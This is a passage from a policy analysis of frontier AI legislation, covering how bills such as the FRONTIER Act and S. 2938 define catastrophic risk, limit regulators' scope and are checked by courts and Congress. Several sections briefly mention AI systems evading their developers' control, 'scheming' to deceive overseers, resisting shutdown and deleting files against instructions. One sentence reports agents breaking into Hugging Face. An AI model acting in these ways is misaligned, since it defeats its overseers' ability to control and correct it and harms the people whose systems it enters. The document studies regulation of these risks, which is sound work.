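The incident must then happen by one of three routes:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available to someone developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
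- The model acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk that meets all these conditions may still fall under one of three exclusions. The first covers information that anyone could get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a chemistry textbook. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third applies when a model works in combination with other software and does not materially contribute to the harm, as when a company uses a model to write the welcome message for a control system that later fails.

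The first route differs from California's, which requires "expert-level assistance" and does not mention cyber weapons. The federal wording covers simpler help, provided it isn't publicly available. This creates a problem when companies release similar models. Suppose a free model already explains a dangerous laboratory step, and a second company's model then gives the same explanation. The exclusion would not protect the second company, because it doesn't count information from other AI models. Yet the company could argue that the explanation was already "publicly available", so its model never met the first route. The drafters could fix this by using the same test of availability in the first route and the exclusion.

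The third exclusion, for risks to which the model did not contribute, adds very little because the definition already requires that the model would materially contribute to the harm. The repetition may still reassure a software company, but a court that assumes every clause has a purpose might look for a meaning the drafters did not intend.

### What the numbers leave to judgment

A scientist can check the 14-day limit on embryo research against a calendar. The figure of 50 casualties is harder to apply because a reviewer has to imagine a future incident and estimate its size. The bill also sets no minimum probability. One reviewer might regard a 1 in 100 chance of a deadly cyberattack as material, and another might say the same of a 1 in 100,000 chance. The second reviewer would find catastrophic risk in far more models under the same definition.

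The definition is still much tighter than "generalizable knowledge" in the Common Rule. A reviewer who wanted to object to biased hiring software would struggle to show how it could cause 51 casualties. Reviewers could expand their scope mainly by accepting less likely catastrophes, and less by counting new kinds of harm.

Reporting duties cover more than catastrophes. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, which includes any unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. California counts these two events only if they cause death or injury. The wider rule makes sense for a warning system because a stolen model may cause harm months later, but the government will also receive reports about many events that were never close to a catastrophe.

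The bill's approval standard requires a second broad judgment. Government-licensed private verifiers would have to assess whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like the Common Rule, the bill limits which harms count but not which benefits.

This standard could be lenient toward valuable models. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $30 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 percent chance of an incident that would do $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the model passes. It would fail only if the chance of the incident rose above 6 percent. Many people would refuse a 5 percent chance of such a disaster whatever the expected benefits, but under the bill that risk would not be a reason to reject the precautions.

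The bill gives verifiers a narrow mandate by defining an assessment as a review of precautions against catastrophic risk. But it does not forbid them to discuss other harms with a phrase like "no harm other than", so a report that added a chapter on bias would go beyond its purpose without breaking an express rule. Federal officials' powers are also limited, because the three main sets of regulations all concern catastrophic risk or the verifiers who assess it. Trahan's office describes this rulemaking authority as "narrow". Officials may also raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them.

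The FRONTIER Act would subject few companies to full review. Only a "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier. Smaller frontier developers would mainly have to publish information and report incidents. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, described the target as "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

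The July bill kept only the frontier-model part of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which its sponsors had released in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as also covering workforce development, AI literacy and international standards. If Congress had passed the June draft, the law would have covered both pandemics caused by engineered viruses and AI lessons in schools, making it harder to argue later that it was meant only for catastrophes.

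### Orders that expire inside a law that does not

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". These emergency orders would have an expiry date, but the Act and the office that administers it would not.

The secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest. If the developer asks for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, the secretary has 30 days to decide, and the order lapses seven days after that decision or at the 45-day limit, whichever comes first. For example, a developer that asked for a hearing on day 3 and received a decision on day 20 would be free of the order on day 27, unless the secretary had issued a final order.

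A final order requires a written finding with reasons, and it lasts 90 days. The secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. Restricting a model for a full year would therefore take one provisional order, one final order and three renewals, with four written findings.

If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final order, the developer may resume work immediately, and a second provisional order against the same activity requires materially different facts. This protects companies from an official who suspends a model and then fails to follow up. It also means that a dangerous model could return to use because of a missed deadline, much as the government's chemical security rules ended when the Senate left for its recess.

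As with federal advisory committees, renewal would not need a vote in Congress. But the secretary would have to justify each renewal anew, publish it with any necessary redactions, and send it to four congressional committees within three days. These conditions would make renewal by habit less likely.

The bill's weak point is its trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk is a chance of future harm, so it can be present today even if the harm is ten years away. Read literally, the definition covers every catastrophic risk that now exists, and the word "imminent" adds nothing, though a court would probably try to give it some effect. A better definition would refer to when the harm is likely to occur, such as "a catastrophic risk in which the incident is likely to occur within 90 days."

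Expiring orders correct mistakes about particular models, but they would do little to limit growth in the office's general rules, because an under secretary could gradually demand more from every company's safety plan without facing a deadline. The bill requires yearly reviews of those rules and yearly reports to Congress, but nothing lapses if legislators ignore the reports.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children or regulate how businesses use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June version would have displaced state laws for three years. The July bill drops this expiry date too, so Congress would no longer have to decide whether the national system had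 worked well enough to keep the states out.

### A broad list of harms with a seven-year limit

S. 2938, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely they are to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means an AI system's attempts to deceive the people in charge of it. It also covers a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

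None of these categories has a minimum size. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that writes 300 words after a user asks for 200 arguably qualifies. The clause on civil liberties, by contrast, could be read too narrowly. It joins its three items with "and", so a strict reader could require all three kinds of erosion at once. The sponsors probably meant any of the three, since the bill's opening section lists civil liberties and labor markets separately among the things AI may put at risk.

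The following invented cases show how far the definitions differ.

| Risk | FRONTIER Act | S. 2938 | Tests under the 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives terrorists unpublished help with a nerve agent that could kill 60 people | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An AI agent acting alone steals $1.2 billion from bank customers | Covered | Probably covered, as loss of control | Covered if the theft is a cyber risk |
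| AI replaces most clerical workers within five years | Not covered | Covered if the erosion of labor markets is significant and the strict reading of "and" fails | Not covered |
| An AI agent ignores an instruction and deletes one small firm's files | Not covered | Covered, as loss of control | Not covered, unless it counts as a cyber risk |

The breadth of S. 2938 does less harm than it would in a licensing law, because the program would mainly produce evidence for Congress rather than approve or reject models based on their test results. Before releasing an advanced system, a company would have to take part and hand over the information officials requested, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. But it could still sell a system that performed badly in the tests.

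A wide definition is easier to justify for a program that gathers evidence than for a regulator. Nobody yet knows which harms will matter most, and testing for labor market effects now could prevent a mistake later. But every developer would have to supply material, possibly including its source code, training data and model weights, for whatever the department chose to study.

The sunset clause, which would end the program after seven years unless Congress renewed it, fits this experimental purpose. But officials would spend those years designing a permanent successor. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and it would have to update the plan every year. The plan would have to include options for licensing and could recommend a new agency. The bill also directs officials to develop options for handling superintelligence, including "potential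 nationalization". Legislators who set up the program because it was temporary might later vote on a much larger one.

The expiry clause also has a gap. It ends "the program", but the duty to take part and the ban on releasing a system without complying are in a separate section with no end date. If Congress failed to renew the program, companies would still have a legal duty to join something that no longer existed. A court might well decide that the duty had lapsed too. If it did not, every new release would be illegal, and the result would resemble the federal freeze on IVF research. Adding the words "and section 4 shall cease to have effect" would resolve this in the developers' favor.

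The FRONTIER Act relies on its definition to prevent mission creep, and if officials stretched that definition, Congress would have to notice and act. S. 2938 has a definition so broad that most kinds of growth would already fall within it, but the program can continue only if Congress votes to renew it. Under the assumptions used in the earlier comparison of renewal cycles, a seven-year cycle would bring four votes before the end of year 35. The program would have about a 63 percent chance of surviving all four, and a 20 percent chance of surviving them with no task added at renewal. The second figure hardly matters here because the mandate already covers most tasks that Congress might add.

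### The AI Safety Review Office

The Senate bill that Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced on December 19, 2024, would have created an office of that name in the Department of Commerce. The office's head could have prohibited the release of a model if it posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security that had not been sufficiently mitigated.

This bill has the strictest harm limit of the American texts. It required developers to test their models before release, but the office "may not require" those tests to cover any risk outside the five categories. The standards for adversarial testing during development had the same limit. Loss of control was not one of the five categories, so a model's resistance to shutdown would have fallen within the office's remit only if it created a listed risk, such as a cyber risk.

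The list sets no minimum number of casualties, so the office's scope could include small chemical or cyber risks that the FRONTIER Act would exclude. The bill partly addressed this by comparing models with a baseline of how easily a person could create the threat without a frontier model. A model that added nothing to what people could already do would add no risk under this test. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's first exclusion, the baseline could include help from smaller AI models.

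The bill also separated what the office could study from what it could act on. Every two years, the office would have had to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report to Congress. Officials who discovered a new danger would have had a proper way to raise it, and no excuse to broaden the meaning of "cyber" to cover it. The 1978 commission on research ethics had suggested a similar arrangement for review boards. It would probably suit an office whose subject is expected to change quickly, although legislators can leave the reports unread.

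### Anthropic's draft and the European rules

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a license under the bill, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the secretary of commerce issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Safety advocates thought Anthropic's bill was too weak. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough".

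The phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" would matter even more in such a system, because the government's power to stop a model would depend entirely on it. A judge who took "imminent" to mean within days might refuse to block a model that could help someone build a weapon over the next year.

The EU AI Act instead uses the term "systemic risk". This means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, which excludes isolated failures. But the definition could cover most of the subjects that American drafters left out, including discrimination and the effects of AI on elections.

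In practice the rules are narrower. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but the four named ones will probably get most of the attention. A code is easier to revise than a statute, as the FDA's changing guidance on medical software showed, so this narrower focus is less secure than it would be in the Act itself.

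The Act has no expiry date, but the Commission's power to amend certain details, including the technical threshold for systemic risk, runs for five years from August 2024. It then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects at least three months before the period ends. Under a usual sunset clause, the power would end if nobody acted. Automatic renewal prevents accidental lapses, but it doesn't force anybody to examine how the Commission has used the power.

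### Two institutes that ministers renamed

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 and later changed the institutes' names and priorities, all without legislation.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also added a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, which extended the institute's work to many crimes that fall far short of a catastrophe.

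The institute has kept a fairly wide research program since then. It launched a fund for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Its staff helped run a study of how well chatbots change people's political opinions, with nearly 77,000 participants. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers biological and cyber capabilities but also includes a survey in which a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year. This is worth studying, but it is hard to call it a security matter. The institute's research evidently stayed broad despite its new name, though the research gives it no power to restrict anyone.

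The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The renamed center kept its work on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and look for hidden foreign influence in them. He gave it another task that has more to do with trade than with safety, which is to help resist foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome to American companies.

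The center began by testing for dangerous abilities, but its scope had widened by the fall of 2025, when it published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on ability, cost and security, and measured how often the models repeated inaccurate narratives favored by the Chinese Communist Party.

Neither case fits the definition of mission creep neatly, because no legislature had fixed the institutes' purpose. Ministers set it, and later ministers changed it. The British institute's purpose changed about 15 months after the institute was announced, and the American institute's after about 19 months. This speed is not surprising, since New Zealand's ethics committees changed almost as quickly when officials controlled their procedures.

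Congress may give the American center its own statutory mandate. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee approved Representative Obernolte's bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding. If the statute listed the center's tasks instead of leaving them to the secretary, it would be harder to change the center's purpose again by press release.

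### Where each text stands in December 2026

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, while Congress has not passed any of the bills discussed above.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 and later amended; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
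| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, 2026; stalled in committee |
| S. 2938 | Introduced September 29, 2025, and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee; not enacted |
| 2024 Senate bill (S. 5616) | Expired when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft | A company proposal, which Anthropic has said it will revise |
| Bill on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Approved by the House science committee in June 2026; not enacted |
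| EU AI Act | In force; duties for models with systemic risk began in August 2025 |

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. But the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said that month that the bill would no longer advance, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*. Faisal blames both rivalry among committees and disagreement over mandatory testing and state laws.

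Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Faisal describes a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed official. The July bill let the secretary of commerce choose the official alone. The outline would also allow corrective orders when a company leaves "serious risks" unaddressed. If the final text does not tie that phrase to the casualty and damage figures, officials could issue orders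 over much smaller harms than the July bill would have allowed.

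## Who enforces a limit on scope, and who may move it?

A limit on scope works only if someone can object when a reviewer crosses it, has a reason to object, and can take the objection to an authority with power over the reviewer. American researchers have almost no such authority. Companies regulated by a federal agency can go to court, which works well against formal rules but badly against informal pressure. Congress can also reserve for itself the power to change a limit, but it can't stop a later Congress from using that power.

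### Appeals from ethics boards

Under 45 CFR 46.112, university officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused (Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*). This protects participants from a dean who wants the grant money, but it also means that further review within the university cannot overturn a refusal.

The provision applies only to "research covered by this policy". The 2018 exclusion puts a historian's interview with a retired senator outside the policy, so federal law allows the provost to overrule a board that refuses to permit it. But a provost who does so takes on the risk of blame that made the board cautious, and gains very little.

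The Common Rule does not give researchers a right to appeal to anyone outside the university. A researcher may respond to a refusal, but the response goes back to the same board. Federal overseers are unlikely to help with a complaint about too much review, because a board that goes beyond the federal minimum has not broken the rules.

Researchers rarely sue. The Common Rule gives them no clearly enforceable right against a university, and the First Amendment restrains governments, not private universities. A professor at a state university has a better argument, but the case could easily outlast the grant, and the board being sued would also review the professor's next study.

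When Sweden's national review authority turns down a study, the applicant has a statutory right to appeal to Önep, the board that also supervises compliance with the law. A current or former judge chairs Önep, and its other members are four people with scientific expertise and two who represent the public. In Denmark, applicants can appeal from a regional health research committee to a national one.

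An appeal body can correct a committee that reads the law more broadly than other committees do, but it can't change the law itself. This is one reason Swedish researchers complained so much about a system that already allowed appeals. In Sweden, the applicant is also formally the institution responsible for the research, so a researcher who wants to appeal needs the employer's support. Önep's two roles may also conflict, since a board that pursues researchers for failing to seek review might hesitate to rule that review was unnecessary.

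Most appeals are against a refusal, which comes too late for a researcher who thinks the law never required an application. A drafter could provide a separate appeal on that question: "A researcher may appeal against a determination that this Act applies, and the appeal body shall decide that question before the Board considers the study."

### What courts do about an agency that exceeds its powers

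Federal agencies face a stronger check because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside agency action "in excess of statutory jurisdiction". To bring such a claim, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the agency caused and the court can remedy. A company that an agency has ordered to do something nearly always has standing.

People who think an agency does too little have a much harder time suing it. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors opposed to abortion could not challenge the FDA's looser rules on the drug mifepristone, because the rules did not require them to do anything. Lawsuits therefore do more to restrain a reviewer that expands its scope than to correct one that neglects its work. AI developers can sue over an excessive demand, but people who might die in a future catastrophe would struggle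 to sue if the reviewer demanded too little. This pushes an AI reviewer toward leniency, the opposite of the pressure on ethics boards.

Until 2024, agencies had an advantage in these cases. Under the doctrine from *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still consider the agency's view.

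This closes one way of expanding a narrow mandate. If officials treated a thousand separate frauds as the single "incident" that the FRONTIER Act requires, they would have won under the old doctrine as long as a judge found that reading reasonable. They now have to persuade the judge that their reading is the best one.

*Loper Bright* helps less where the statute explicitly gives officials a choice. The U.S. House bill directs the under secretary to update the rules on safety plans as the under secretary "determines to be necessary or appropriate". A court would check that an update stayed within the Act and had a rational explanation, but not whether it was the best option. In its 2025 ruling on the Utah railway, the Supreme Court told judges to interpret the statute themselves but to defer to the agency's judgments about facts and detail.

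Courts would probably do little to limit "material risk," the bill's most elastic term. A judge can say what the term means in general, but whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of a deadly cyberattack is material for a particular model depends on technical estimates, and most judges would hesitate to replace the government's figures with their own.

*Loper Bright* moves the power to interpret a law from officials to judges, but judges may also read it broadly. British judges, for example, held that an Act referring to fertilization covered cloned embryos, because they thought Parliament had meant to include them.

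A second doctrine, the major questions doctrine, requires an agency to point to clear authorization from Congress when it asserts authority of vast economic or political significance. The Court applied this reasoning in 2021 to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had banned many evictions during the pandemic. The agency relied on a 1944 law that allows measures to stop disease from spreading between states and gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Court thought these examples a poor basis for controlling the landlord-tenant relationship across most of the country.

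The major questions doctrine would probably stop an AI office from using a law on catastrophic risk to regulate hiring throughout the economy, but it is a poor defense against gradual growth. Ethics boards expanded through longer forms and a wider idea of harm, and no single step was large enough to look like a major question. An AI office could expand in the same way by adding a few pages to every safety plan each year.

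Timing also matters when an agency's scope grows gradually, because plaintiffs generally have six years to challenge a federal rule. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this period starts when the rule injures the plaintiff, not when the agency issues it. A company founded in 2045 could therefore challenge a rule from 2030 for exceeding the agency's scope. But useful rules also remain open to challenge as long as new companies appear.

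### Requests that never reach a judge

Courts normally review only "final" agency action, which completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. Guidance often has no such consequences formally. The FRONTIER Act requires public notice and comment for each regulation but does not mention guidance. If the under secretary published an optional template for safety plans with a section on job losses, companies might all fill in that section, because the same official licenses the verifiers who assess them. The office's scope would then have grown without a rule that anyone could easily challenge.

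A private request is even harder to review. In late 2026 three AI companies told the government that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration asked them to pause that work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had. A day later, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused it.

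The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, is also considering formal restrictions, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Constantin reports that the rules could require security clearances for such research and give the agency a first look at the findings. If the NSA made these restrictions binding, a company could ask a court what law authorized them. While the pause remains a request, a court has little to set aside.

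Encryption is close to the NSA's central purpose, so the request is not a clear case of mission creep. VandeHei also describes a broader practice in which the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and he says the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the government's handling of the encryption problem. He does not name the models or explain the legal basis for stopping them, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone exceeded a limit.

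The companies have good reasons to cooperate. They may agree that the work is dangerous, and a lawsuit could expose their secrets or damage relations with an agency whose help they need. Other people who lose from the arrangement would find it hard to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users who complained that officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, because the users had not shown that the officials were likely to cause them further harm.

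Much federal AI policy now rests on cooperation of this kind. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They also report that in October the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. A voluntary program can move quickly, and companies can leave it, at least in theory. But the participants can agree to change what it covers at any time, and no legislature has set a limit on its scope.

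A statute could expose informal requests without banning them: "An official who asks a developer to delay, restrict or abandon work on a frontier model shall record the request and the reason for it, and send both to the responsible committees of Congress within seven days." A classified annex could protect secrets. This reporting rule would not depend on a company's willingness to sue, although officials might still avoid recording their requests.

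### A new definition by joint resolution

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 in the U.S. Senate, has an unusual procedure for changing its scope. The secretary of energy may propose a rule that redefines which AI systems the act covers, but the new definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution has the force of law, so both houses must pass it, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each house override a veto.

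*INS v. Chadha* (1983) rules out a simpler design, in which the secretary's definition would take effect unless the House or the Senate objected. Congress had put vetoes of this kind into many statutes before the Supreme Court struck them down in that case. An immigration judge had lawfully suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. The House then used its statutory veto to cancel the suspension for Chadha and five others, without a vote in the Senate or the president's signature.

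The Court ruled for Chadha. It reasoned that the House had changed people's legal rights, which is a legislative act, and that the Constitution allows Congress to legislate only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. A veto by both houses that bypassed the president would also fail.

The approval procedure in S. 2938 avoids this problem because nothing changes until Congress passes a law in the ordinary way. The table compares this procedure with the alternatives when an official wants to widen a definition.

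| Procedure | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to stop the new definition | Valid after *Chadha*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official decides alone | It takes effect | A new law, or a successful lawsuit | Yes, within limits Congress sets |
| One-house veto | It takes effect | A majority in either house | No |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | It takes effect | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house | Yes |
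| Joint resolution of approval, as in S. 2938 | The old definition stays | Enough opposition in either house, or a veto that Congress fails to override | Yes |

Including a one-house veto anyway could make mission creep worse. In Chadha's case, the Court struck down the veto but left in place the attorney general's power to suspend deportations. If a court did the same to an AI statute, an official whom Congress had meant to supervise could widen the definition alone.

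Disapproval by joint resolution is lawful but weak. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 allows Congress to cancel new agency rules this way, with limited debate in the Senate. Congress used it successfully only once in the Act's first 20 years. Presidents will usually veto a resolution that cancels a rule their own administration has just made, so the procedure works mainly after a change of administration.

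Approval is much harder to obtain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026. Even with those majorities, they would lack the 60 votes the Senate usually needs to end debate and the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump, so they could not widen the definition without Republican help. S. 2938 also does not guarantee a vote on the secretary's proposal, so a committee could ignore it.

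Requiring a joint resolution strongly protects against officials widening the program's scope, but it applies only to which AI systems the program may test. Officials could still take up new harms by interpreting the bill's broad list. A stricter bill would require a joint resolution for any rule or guidance that extended the definition of either the systems or the harms.

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials may only raise the thresholds, so they can release companies from the law but can't bring in new ones. Every two years, the under secretary must consider whether to raise them, and must choose the level that best captures models posing catastrophic risk. That level could one day be lower than the current threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

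### What an exclusivity clause can do

Limiting one office's mandate does not stop other officials from taking the actions that office is barred from taking. The FRONTIER Act addresses this for emergency action by making its own procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law can authorize such a restriction only if it "expressly refers" to that section of the Act. A restriction that violates this rule is unenforceable, and the developer may sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

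Requiring an express reference guards against the familiar argument that a later, more general law implicitly lifted a limit. In 1978 Congress declared its surveillance statutes the exclusive means for the government to wiretap people in the United States. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications without a warrant. The Justice Department argued that Congress had permitted this by authorizing military force against those responsible for the attacks, although the authorization did not mention wiretaps. In 2008 Congress responded by specifying that only an express authorization would count in future.

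The AI bill's exclusivity clause would block similar reliance on old emergency laws. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 for the Korean War, to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Under the clause, a president could not use that Act to suspend a model as an imminent catastrophic risk, because a law from 1950 does not refer to a section written in 2026.

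But the clause covers only action taken wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who cited espionage or export control would have a good argument that it did not apply. It also covers only restrictions on particular developers' work, so it does not limit growth in the office's general rules.

The clause's effect on informal requests is uncertain. The words "any action that has the purpose or effect" of limiting a developer's work seem broad enough to include a private request to pause. But the remedy is to make the action unenforceable, which changes nothing if the developer has already agreed to pause. Only the developer may sue under the clause, and it has already chosen to cooperate.

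The bill's rules on court review leave a further gap. A provisional order can suspend a model for up to 45 days, and until the secretary of commerce issues a final order, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. An official could therefore suspend a model over a harm outside the definition, and if the secretary then let the order lapse, a court might never rule on whether the Act allowed the suspension. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show adequate evidence, but the secretary also appoints the hearing officer and decides the outcome.

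One argument for this delay is that a judge who suspended an order in the first week might release a model that was about to cause a disaster. A drafter could keep the order in force while letting the court decide, within 14 days, only whether the harm the secretary describes would fall within the definition if the secretary's facts were true. The judge would not need to weigh technical evidence.

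No exclusivity clause can bind a later Congress. A new law could repeal the section, or give another agency the same power "notwithstanding section 8 of the FRONTIER Act". Even a requirement that later laws expressly refer to the section is only an instruction about how to read them. The Supreme Court said in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that Congress remains free to depart from such instructions and needs no particular wording to do so. If a later statute clearly gave the president power to suspend AI models, a court would probably follow it even if it didn't name the section.

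The clause still helps prevent accidental expansions of scope. Congress passes spending and defense laws of more than a thousand pages, and officials may later find broad phrases in them. Under the clause, a judge would start by assuming that such a phrase did not cover AI models. Legislators who wanted a wider power would normally have to write it explicitly, where opponents could see it.

### Written reasons, audits and budgets

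Written reasons are a weaker check, but they make the other checks more effective. American courts judge an agency's action by the reasons it gave at the time, so an official who cited the wrong harm can't substitute a better one in court. The FRONTIER Act requires written findings for final orders, but they need not name the kind of catastrophe or estimate its size. A tighter clause would read: "The finding shall state which part of the definition applies, the expected number of deaths or serious injuries or amount of property damage, and the probability of the incident."

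Officials could still invent a scenario in which almost any model causes 51 casualties. But they would have to publish the improbable chain of events, and rivals, journalists and judges could compare it with earlier findings. If officials gradually accepted less likely catastrophes, the published findings would show it.

Someone also has to review the whole record, because mission creep is easier to see across many decisions than in one. The FRONTIER Act requires GAO, Congress's auditor, to report each year on the market for private verifiers, covering how many there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are of the industry. It does not require GAO to check whether the office or the verifiers have kept to catastrophic risk. Outsiders could not easily check this themselves, because companies may redact the published assessments and the full versions are exempt from freedom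 of information requests.

GAO could audit scope fairly simply by drawing a random sample of the corrective actions that verifiers had recommended and counting those with no link to a listed harm. If 30 out of 200, or 15 percent, had no link, the true share would probably lie between 10 and 20 percent. If a second audit three years later found 50 out of 200, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the increase, and Congress would have evidence of drift that did not depend on companies' complaints. Human-subjects review has never had a regular count like this, which is partly why writers on ethics creep still rely on testimony.

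An audit does not compel anyone to act. The Department of Homeland Security rejected GAO's advice on vetting chemical workers, and an AI office could do the same. The law could give audits some force by requiring the office to withdraw any demand that the auditor could not connect to a listed harm, unless the office published a justification within 60 days. This would make the auditor a second reviewer of scope, so the auditor's mandate would need to be equally narrow.

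Congress can also limit scope with a rider, which is a condition attached to a spending law. A rider might provide that "none of the funds made available by this Act may be used to require a developer to assess any risk other than catastrophic risk". Federal officials take riders seriously because spending money in breach of one can violate the law and lead to discipline. The rider on edited embryos has been effective for more than a decade, but a new majority can drop a rider without repealing anything.

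A cap on the office's budget alone would restrain it less, because the FRONTIER Act makes the largest developers pay for their own verification. A requirement that took officials 200 hours to write might take five companies 4,000 hours each to meet, or 20,000 hours in all. Cutting the office's staff would hardly discourage such a requirement, because the companies would do 99 percent of the work. A budget limit would work better if it also counted the hours that companies spend on compliance.

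## Could a narrow mandate miss the catastrophe it was written for?

A narrow mandate could miss a catastrophe that doesn't fit its definition, or one caused by a model that falls below its threshold for review. The FRONTIER Act would let officials act on an attack that might kill 60 people but not on a stock market crash. It would also miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learned to train them with less computing power.

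### The case for a wider mandate

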